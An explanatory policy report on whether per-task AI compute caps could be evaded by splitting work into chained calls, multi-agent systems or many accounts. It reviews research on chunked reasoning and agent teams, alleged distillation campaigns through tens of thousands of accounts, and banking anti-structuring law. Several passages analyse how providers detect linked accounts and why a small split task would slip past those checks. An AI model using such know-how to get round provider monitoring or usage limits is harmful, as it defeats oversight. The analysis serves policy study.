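Many models can already do much of the reasoning in chunks without special training, so more people could use the method to get around a cap. The 1.5-billion-parameter model matched its normal performance with 8,000-token chunks before any of the new training. Aghajohari and colleagues also tried two much larger open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, without training them or telling them about the procedure. With 16,000-token chunks, Qwen3 matched or beat its performance with one long chain, and GPT-OSS came close to its own. With 8,000-token chunks, both fell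 behind.

The models also solved nearly the same number of problems either way. On the 198 science questions, GPT-OSS's majority answer was right 161 times when it reasoned in chunks and 159 times when it reasoned in a single chain. Qwen3's was right 138 times both ways.

Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task where the method would fail and chose crosswords. A solver has to remember every word already in the grid, and deleting old reasoning can delete those words. On 7 × 7 grids, both models did about as well in chunks as in a single chain. On 14 × 14 grids, they did worse but still produced some valid solutions.

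The size of the handoff matters more than the length of the job. A long chain of reasoning can pass through a small handoff if the useful results so far fit inside it. In an extreme case, Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B lasted longer on the running-total task when it saw only the most recent turns. It needed only the latest total, and the older turns mainly exposed it to its own mistakes. A large software project is more like the big crossword. But under a cap of 1 million tokens, a user could carry over hundreds of thousands of tokens instead of 4,000, so the crossword result probably overstates the difficulty.

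### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

Later work lets the model decide what to keep. In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses when to stop and summarize its progress. The next round starts with only the question and the latest summary. The process ends when the model writes a conclusion instead of another summary.

In training, the model first imitates examples in which software has cut long reasoning into pieces of up to 6,000 tokens, with summaries of up to 1,000 tokens between them. Reinforcement learning then rewards every round of a run if the final answer is right, so an early summary that makes a later success possible gets credit for it.

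On the 2024 AIME, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Aghajohari and colleagues used scored 50.9% after this training, compared with 38.8% after ordinary long-reasoning training. It used more tokens, about 23,400 per problem instead of 18,300, but took 103 seconds instead of 175 because the model attended to less text in each round. A chain of short calls is slower than parallel attempts, but it isn't necessarily slower than the single long run it replaces. A 4-billion-parameter model gained much less, scoring 52.3% against 50.3%, so the large gain may not carry over to bigger models.

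Three of Yan and colleagues' further tests bear directly on splitting, and in each the trained model's score fell slightly from 50.9%. Two of them cut off reasoning at points the model didn't choose, as a cap would. Forcing a summary after every 5,000 tokens lowered the score to 48.4%, and forcing one at random intervals lowered it to 47.9%. The third replaced the model's own summaries with those of another model, as a user might do for handoffs, and lowered the score to 48.4%.

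When the original, untrained version of the model continued the work from the summaries, it did noticeably worse, and it added almost nothing when it took over after the second round. This is partly because the untrained model was weaker at mathematics to begin with. The result still suggests that a user who moves a job between providers should worry about whether the next model can use the summaries.

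All of this evidence comes from small models and short problems. McFadyen and colleagues' summarised runs cover longer jobs, but the models in those runs often had their files to work from as well as the summaries.

### When the provider hides the reasoning

Delethink needs the raw text of the reasoning, which is easy to get from an open model running on the user's own hardware. A commercial provider can withhold that text, charging for the reasoning tokens but showing the customer only the answer, or a short summary of the reasoning. The user then can't carry forward the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning, only what the model put in its visible answer.

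A provider could also return the reasoning in an encrypted form that only its own systems can read. The customer could send it back so the model can continue, but couldn't use it with a competitor's model. Sending it back would also show the provider that the two calls belong together, which someone evading a cap would want to hide.

How much the user loses by dropping the reasoning between calls depends on what the next call needs. With a running total, the user loses nothing, because each answer contains everything that matters. Sinha and colleagues' Qwen3 models could continue from their earlier answers without seeing the reasoning behind them. With an unfinished proof, a bare answer such as "not solved yet" is useless to the next call, but the user can ask the model to end each call with notes on what it has established, what failed and what to try next.

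Such notes serve much the same purpose as the summaries in InftyThink+, which worked better than raw text. Yan and colleagues compared their results with the published scores for Delethink, which used the same starting model and training problems, and the summaries gave higher scores throughout training. Models without that training write worse notes. Before reinforcement learning, replacing the model's summaries with another model's raised its score on the 2024 contest from 29.5% to 32.4%, so its own summaries were probably leaving out things it needed. Hidden reasoning would therefore reduce a user's accuracy somewhat and use some tokens in every call for writing notes, but it probably wouldn't prevent the user from chaining calls.

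## Software that divides a job among many AI agents

Ordinary software already splits jobs into hundreds of calls for reasons unrelated to caps. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It takes a step, such as a web search or a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. Each step needs at least one call. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a job, often with one acting as the orchestrator. How well this works depends heavily on the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that dividing the work raised scores by as much as 81% on financial research and lowered them by as much as 70% on a planning game.

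### Rebuilding Linux programs with subagents

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used agents to write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, without looking at the existing code. A lead agent ran each stage and gave small jobs to subagents. For a program such as the text-search tool grep, the work went roughly like this:

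1. A subagent on a small, cheap model fetches the manual page. The lead agent turns the manual into a checklist, with one entry for each documented behaviour, and writes tests for the entries.
2. The lead agent designs the program. A critic subagent compares the design with the manual and the checklist, and the lead agent revises it until the critic has no more objections. A human decides what to do where the manual is unclear.
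3. The lead agent hands checklist entries to fresh subagents, which work at the same time if their entries don't depend on each other. Each subagent starts with an empty context and gets only its instructions, its entry and the code it needs.
4. The agents write code, run the tests and fix what fails until the program passes all of them. The lead agent merges the results, and an audit of the finished program follows.

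Shafique and colleagues divided the work this way because models do better on small, clearly specified problems, and because giving each subagent a clean context keeps one subagent's mistakes from spreading to the next. Parallel work also saves time. Someone trying to stay under a per-task compute cap would want almost the same design.

They then fed random input to the programs to see which ones would crash or hang. The new versions were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so, although they were more likely to hang. This is good evidence that divided work can produce usable software, at least with a detailed manual and an expert in charge. But the comparison was with human programmers, so it doesn't measure how much dividing the work helped or hurt.

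### One agent compared with several

Kim and colleagues did compare divided and undivided work. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks in five arrangements, 260 combinations in all. One arrangement was a single agent, and the other four used several. In the first of these four, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without checking them. In the second, a lead agent directed subagents; in the third, the agents discussed the problem as equals; and in the fourth, a lead agent directed subagents that could also talk to each other. All five arrangements used the same prompts and tools. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change in two of the other arrangements.

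| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst's research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

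In PlanCraft, an agent has to make items in the video game Minecraft. All four multi-agent arrangements did worse than the single agent, and the best scored 39.1% lower, so recovered capability ranged from 30% to 61%. In the recorded runs, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team with a lead agent assigned the recipe look-up to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

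The finance tasks had parts that agents could do separately. A single agent read its sources one after another and didn't get far with any of them. Under a lead agent, one subagent read the regulatory news, another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. Kim and colleagues also rated each set of tasks for complexity on a scale from 0 to 1. Finance Agent and PlanCraft got nearly the same rating, 0.41 and 0.42, so nobody could have predicted from it that Finance Agent would gain 81% and PlanCraft would lose 70%.

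The single agent's score was a better predictor. When it was above about 45%, adding agents usually lowered performance. Division also seemed to hurt tasks more when they needed many tools, but the evidence for that was weaker. A statistical model built on these and other measurements picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back to test it, though it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. A cap would presumably target hard jobs, where single agents often fail and division has the most room to help. But division doesn't always help on hard jobs. Single agents completed only about a third of the Terminal-Bench jobs, and adding a lead agent still lowered the score.

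Spreading a job over several providers also means mixing models. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web research tasks. Those with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams whose agents worked as equals scored 2 points higher. This is a small test, but it suggests that spreading work over providers lowers quality unless they all offer models of similar strength.

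### What a handoff leaves out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect losses. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the message that one agent passes to another. Since M comes entirely from C, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

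I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In plain terms, an agent with the full record could always write the summary itself and then work only from that. Having the full record can therefore never make the best achievable result worse.

Work that has to happen in order suffers most, because every step depends on all the handoffs before it. Suppose each handoff has a 98% chance of including everything the next agent needs, and nobody notices when something is missing. The chance that nothing is lost is then 67% over 20 handoffs and 13% over 100. If 100 subagents report separately to a lead agent, about 98 of the reports are complete, and the other two don't affect the rest. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a similar penalty for sequential work from a formal model of which agents can observe what, but compares it with published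 results only qualitatively.

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require combining several facts, giving one agent and five kinds of team the same budget of reasoning tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% accuracy and the teams averaged between 38.7% and 42.3%. The team that passed its work along step by step did worst. On one set of questions, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a smaller budget, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the step-by-step team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the team had written down the right answer in its reasoning but gave a different final answer.

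The theorem assumes that a model makes perfect use of everything in its context, which weakens its force in practice. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context with random tokens, the single agent was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, the step-by-step team did better. The theorem also assumes that the message contains nothing the single agent didn't have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that agents can't add information by talking if they all start with the same material, but they may be able to if each holds different evidence. For example, a subagent that has just read a company's filings has new information to report.

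The losses in PlanCraft probably overstate the problem for someone splitting a large job. Kim and colleagues' runs averaged only about 4,800 reasoning tokens, so even short messages between agents used up much of the budget. Under a cap of 1 million tokens, a subagent could receive 20,000 tokens of background and send back a 2,000-token report, which together would use 2.2% of its allowance. Splitting can also work when steps have to happen in order, as MAKER showed, provided each handoff can hold the current state of the job.

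### Equal compute and extra compute

Many of the reported gains from multi-agent systems come from comparisons in which the team of agents used more compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared when the single model's answer was chosen by a vote among several attempts. Teams averaged 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used voting or had a matched budget.

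Discussion is expensive because the agents have to read each other's answers. If K agents discuss a question for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers, the discussion costs as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the length of an answer as a share of prompt and answer together. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 20 answers. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a vote among five answers 74.7%, and a two-round discussion among five agents 71.5%. The discussion cost more than the vote and did worse.

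It is less clear whether Kim and colleagues held compute equal. They write that every arrangement had the same total of reasoning tokens, but they describe a limit on the number of iterations, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts the study as only approximately matched. Teams took 58% to 515% more turns than the single agent, and the paper's figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that they used about 1.3 to 4.8 times as many tokens. If so, the teams did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft despite using more compute, and some of their gain on Finance Agent may have come from the extra compute rather than from dividing the work.

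*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design their own teams of agents. These systems cost up to ten times as much as a vote among five answers, and usually did worse. To check whether unsuitable tasks were the reason, the researchers wrote 588 problems that divide naturally. Each problem gives a month of share prices and several investors' trades, and asks which investor could reach a profit target first or last. The automatic systems still did worse than the vote. The researchers also designed their own team, in which ordinary code sent each investor's figures to separate agents. It gave better results for its cost, except with the older model GPT-4o. As with MAKER, people planned how to divide the work, and someone evading a cap might have to do the same.

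Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, published in June 2025, reports that a lead agent with subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed, while the multi-agent system divided up the work and succeeded. Anthropic said such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". According to Anthropic figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, agents in ordinary use consume about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By those figures, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although the two may have been doing different jobs.

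A gain that comes from using more total compute still counts for a user trying to get around a per-task cap. Studies that compare systems at equal compute help estimate the overhead of splitting, which would be about 275% on Anthropic's figures, but a user with enough compute to cover that overhead cares only about the final result.

### A compiler written in 2,000 sessions

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, is the most detailed account of a large team. It describes how 16 agents spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The previous version of the model had produced a working compiler, but not one that could handle large real projects.

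This system had no lead agent. Each agent worked in a loop of sessions, started every session with an empty context, and chose its own next task. It claimed the task by creating a small text file in a shared folder, so that other agents would leave it alone. Agents handed off work through the code itself and through progress notes that they kept up to date. No component had to hold the whole job in its context.

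Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. An average session used a little over 1 million tokens, about 70,000 of them written. Each session made many calls, so a typical call used far fewer tokens. The whole project used more than 2,000 times the example cap, though probably no single call exceeded it.

Division worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the kernel's files, leaving a random selection to the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs.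 Checking parts of the kernel separately made it possible to divide a job that had seemed indivisible, but it took an expert to think of a way to do that.

Carlini didn't run a single agent on the same budget, so the project can't show whether 16 agents were better than one. It does show that a job of 2 billion tokens can be split into 2,000 pieces and still produce a compiler. However, the compiler produced slow code, and towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones.

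### Many small calls as normal use

Dividing work among agents is becoming routine. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer behind the coding agent Claude Code, told an interviewer that in most sessions "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting", according to Fortune (2026). He also described a developer who used parallel agents to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in six days, compared with an estimate of about a year for a human team.

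A stream of small machine-written calls, each with a clean context and a narrow brief, is therefore not a sign of evasion. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom split jobs to evade a cap, and it flags every account that makes more than a thousand small calls a day. If it flags all 100 evaders and 2% of the other customers, it flags about 20,100 accounts, and only about one in 200 of them belongs to an evader. Many of the others would be companies using agents as intended, probably among the provider's largest customers.

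Tests of single calls also miss behaviour that emerges when reasoning, tools and searches work together, as Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. One agent's task can involve hundreds of calls. The poster's example is a hacking agent built on a model too small to reach the training thresholds. With an ordinary budget and no tools, the model scores below the level that would count as dangerous. As an agent, it can list a target's weak points, look up newly published flaws and try one attack after another.

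The poster overstates how much compute such work can take, suggesting that it can far exceed the compute used to train the model. All of a model's users together may use that much, but a typical job does not. Carlini's compiler would have taken about 4 × 10^20 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters, or roughly 1/8,000 of the poster's figure for training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

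Caparelli Piochi's proposed reforms include testing models for dangerous abilities at the largest budget customers can use, which would help if the tests covered whole agent systems. Another is to have providers declare the maximum reasoning budget for each call. This repeats the mistake the poster criticises, because an agent can make hundreds of calls that each stay within the declared maximum. Counting tokens across the whole job would avoid this, but a cap of 1 million tokens per job would prohibit Carlini's compiler, or attach legal duties to it, even though nobody involved was trying to evade anything.

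## Copying campaigns that ran through tens of thousands of accounts

No compute cap is in force, so there are no cases of anyone evading one. The nearest real case is a series of campaigns, running since late 2024, in which Chinese developers allegedly used American AI models through thousands of accounts at once. Their aim was distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a great many questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate its answers.

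Developers routinely distill their own models, but the big American providers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China. The operators were therefore evading a ban on access rather than a limit on compute, but they spread their use over accounts, resellers and providers, as someone splitting a task to stay under such a limit might.

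### Twenty-six exchanges per account per day

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

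A bigger campaign followed. In a letter to the US Senate's banking committee dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). That works out at

28,800,000 exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day.

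One programmer with a coding agent can make that many calls in a few minutes, so a limit on each account would be unlikely to catch that volume. Together, the accounts made 640,000 exchanges a day.

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens. With a limit of 1 million tokens per account per day, an account making 26 exchanges a day could average about 38,000 tokens per exchange. Most questions and answers are far shorter, although a single call in a long coding job can be longer. If the calls had averaged 100,000 tokens, each account could have made only ten a day, and the operators would have needed 64,000 accounts to keep the same pace.

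The operators also used their accounts unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese companies and gives enough detail to work out a daily rate for several campaigns. The table adds these rates to the figures from the June letter. The rate for Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, assumes that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts.

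| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have blocked most of Alibaba's traffic at its peak, but it would also have cut off many ordinary programmers partway through the day. Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to get around it, not many more than the 25,000 it had allegedly used that spring. How well a per-account limit works therefore depends on how much additional accounts cost.

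### Several providers at once

Each provider sees only its own share of the traffic. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and deliberately spread the work across providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that nobody would see all of it. When a provider blocked one route, software moved the traffic to another.

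The published accounts look incomplete. The agencies say StepFun drew on four Claude models, but neither of Anthropic's reports attributes a campaign to StepFun. Anthropic lists Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies leave out. Anthropic also counted more than 23 million exchanges with Moonshot between May and July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation against OpenAI's models that began in the first week of July, and OpenAI blames Moonshot for it, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, so neither provider could have worked out Moonshot's total from its own records.

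Zhipu came closest to dividing one job between providers. Its researchers wrote hacking exercises, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic could tell that a second provider was involved, presumably because the grading requests contained the other model's answers. Passing results between providers can reveal a split job in this way, but sending each provider its own unrelated questions would not.

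When an operation gives different models different roles, one provider may see little of it. In a fraud described in the same report, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude wrote as invented people, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies to the studio's paid human staff, and a third model made pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

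### Whose calls are they?

Resellers make the counting even harder. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 servers that pass customers' requests on to American models. Each server can carry requests from several people, but the provider sees only the server.

A customer's work may be spread over many accounts, each of which may also carry other customers' work. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The total usage of such an account therefore doesn't measure any one customer's usage.

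Not all of this traffic is copying. Team Cymru couldn't read the requests, so it couldn't confirm any distillation. Seventeen of the servers sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received. That ratio might mean large-scale automated querying, but it would also fit ordinary coding agents, which reread a long record at every call. For example, the agents that wrote Carlini's compiler read about 14 tokens for every token they wrote.

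Even with complete records, it may be unclear who should count as the user. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training. A per-task cap would need a rule for whether such a call belongs to the person who wrote the request or the company that forwarded it. Osogami's problem of reused results also arose on a commercial scale when SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, which gave it those answers without making the calls.

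### Denials and doubts about the numbers

The Chinese government rejects the allegations. A foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June letter. The article quotes a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who saw an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors.

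Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Still, the numbers come from the companies making the charge. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, treats them as allegations without independent verification and as lower bounds that cover different periods. The government's advisory has at least one date wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025.

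Moderate errors in the counts hardly matter for the question of splitting. If Alibaba's operators had half as many accounts as Anthropic thinks, each account would have averaged 51 exchanges a day, which is still unremarkable.

The amount of capability the copying produced is harder to determine. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. SCSP points out that benchmark scores can't separate what Chinese companies gained by distillation from what their own engineers achieved. The campaigns are useful evidence on whether providers can link accounts, but they can't give a figure for recovered capability.

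### How Anthropic linked the accounts

Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt it saw, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest customer might write the same prompt, but this one looked suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times, through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

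Other links came from the accounts themselves. DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in identical patterns, with coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the connection between them harder to see, but some of the data attached to its requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and could confirm the attribution.

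Finding the accounts did not necessarily stop a campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. DeepSeek went from 150,000 exchanges in the February report to 12.1 million in two weeks of July.

The two Alibaba totals raise a further doubt. The June letter gave a total of 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, while the September report gave over 151 million from May to July. The periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. Even if all 28.8 million fell in May and early June, that leaves at least 122 million for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either the campaign grew rapidly after Anthropic identified it, or the first count missed much of the traffic.

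A per-task cap needs a reasonably complete total while the task is running or soon afterwards, so it would be a serious problem if the first count was far too low. Carlini's compiler took two weeks, and many jobs take hours. A provider that needs months to link the calls could help a regulator impose a fine but couldn't stop the job.

### What providers did next

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against all of them together. It also blocks requests that its detection software identifies with high confidence as part of a campaign. If it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require customers to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't.

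Other measures make copied answers less useful for training another model. For example, Claude now summarizes its reasoning. This would do little to enforce a compute cap, because someone splitting a task can usually manage without the full reasoning.

The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. That would hurt someone splitting a task, but it would also give paying customers flagged by mistake worse answers without telling them. In the earlier example, those customers outnumbered evaders by about 200 to one.

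Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That is a major setback for anyone who needs millions of answers to train a model, but it would matter much less to someone with one large task. Alibaba's traffic from May to July averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. A 99% cut would still leave 16,000 a day, enough to run the 130-call job more than 100 times.

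### What providers tell each other

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It gave other providers its findings about the dating apps, and Team Cymru gave the affected companies the addresses of the servers it had found. The agencies also want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity across their systems, so they can spot a campaign spread over all of them.

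This kind of sharing helps a provider recognize a known offender. A cap that covered several providers would also need a running total of each customer's compute, including those nobody suspects. Competitors may hesitate to share even less information than that. Anthropic has asked the government to clarify antitrust rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026), probably because cooperation between rivals can violate them.

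Providers would also have less reason to look for customers who split tasks to get under a cap than to look for distillation. Distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year, according to Bloomberg figures that ChinaTechNews cites, whereas a customer who splits a task pays for every token, including the splitting overhead. Without a legal duty and some risk of a penalty, a provider would gain little by finding that customer.

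### One split task would leave a smaller trace

The job of 130 calls is about 1/220,000 the size of the campaign in the June letter. Even with a new account for every call, it would need 130 accounts, compared with the campaign's 25,000. Anthropic's methods depended heavily on enormous volume and repetition. A job this small doesn't have the volume, and it has the repetition only if the user sends the same question 130 times. Alibaba and the other accused companies had money and staff that few users have, but a single task wouldn't require those resources.

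Bans also disrupt copying less than they disrupt a split task. Every answer is useful for training on its own, so an operator who loses a fifth of the accounts loses about a fifth of the data. When a task is split into a chain of calls, a ban can interrupt every later call. A user who has kept the last handoff can resume elsewhere and lose only one call's work, but a user whose files were in the banned account might have to start again. The campaigns don't show how well a chain would survive bans, because their requests were mostly independent.

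Anthropic also had a simpler case to prove than a provider enforcing a per-task compute cap would. It could ban any account it had tied to a company barred from using Claude, however little that account had used. Under a cap, all 130 accounts might belong to permitted customers making permitted calls, and the provider would have to show that the calls served one task.

The record includes only the campaigns that somebody detected. Moonshot's rate is the lowest in the table, at about six exchanges per account per day, and nobody knows whether other operators used lower rates and escaped notice.

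## How the law stops people splitting cash deposits and cold medicine purchases

American banks and pharmacies have dealt for decades with small transactions that are each legal but add up to something the government wants to know about or prevent. A drug dealer can deposit a large sum of cash $9,500 at a time, or buy enough packets of cold tablets to make methamphetamine. Federal law deals with both by adding the small amounts together, and government auditors have studied how well that works.

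### Adding up cash

A US bank must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The transaction still goes ahead. The report names the people involved and goes into a database, run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), that investigators can search. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

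The threshold for reporting cash transactions is still $10,000 in the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, current to 13 August 2026. Loudermilk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), a bill before the House, would raise it to $30,000. FinCEN's director said in July that the Treasury might act on its own, as Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. The threshold has fallen to $1,000 for certain money services businesses near the Mexican border in Texas and New Mexico, according to Blankenship (2026) in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*.

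Under the aggregation rule, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000, either in or out, in one business day. All the bank's US branches count as one bank, so three deposits of $4,000 at three branches on a Tuesday make a reportable $12,000. The rule doesn't combine the same deposits if they are made on three different days or at three different banks.

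It isn't always obvious whether two deposits count as the same person's. BankersOnline's *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012) discusses a married couple who deposit $11,000 in one day, with the wife putting $4,000 into their joint account and the husband putting $7,000 into a business account. If the business is a separate legal entity, the bank doesn't add the two deposits together, because the depositors and the beneficiaries are different. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation* follows up an earlier ruling about someone who owned three companies and regularly paid one company's bills from another's account.

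The bank also has to know that the deposits are linked, and banks differ in how much they record about who makes them. Suppose someone the bank doesn't know deposits $6,000 in cash into a restaurant's account in the morning and $6,000 into a shop's account in the afternoon. One large bank told GAO that it records who makes each cash deposit of $500 or more, so it would probably connect the two. Three other large banks don't collect that information below $10,000, so they might never connect them. A compute cap with the same test would give providers a reason not to build tools for linking accounts, because they would have no duty to act on links they couldn't see.

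Other businesses face stricter rules. A casino is treated as knowing whatever an employee learns at work, including from examining its books and logs (CustomsMobile, *§ 1021.313*). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a merchant combines instalments paid for one transaction or for related ones, so a buyer can't avoid a report on a $30,000 car by paying $5,000 in cash at a time. This is close to adding up all the computing for one goal, and some environmental rules treat divided projects in a similar way. But an AI provider may not know which calls serve the same goal, whereas a car dealer knows which car each payment is for.

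### The crime of splitting

Anyone can get around the one-day, one-bank rule by using more days or more banks, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to "structure" a transaction, or to help someone else do so, for the purpose of evading the report. Before then, several federal appeals courts had held that breaking up a cash transaction wasn't an offence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived guide for prosecutors. The penalty is now up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

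The best-known case began in October 1988, when Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official explained that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check, and provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks. Prosecutors charged him, his wife and the casino employee.

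Ratzlaf admitted that he had wanted to avoid the reports. He argued that prosecutors also had to prove he knew splitting was illegal, because the criminal penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by a 5–4 vote and reversed his conviction.

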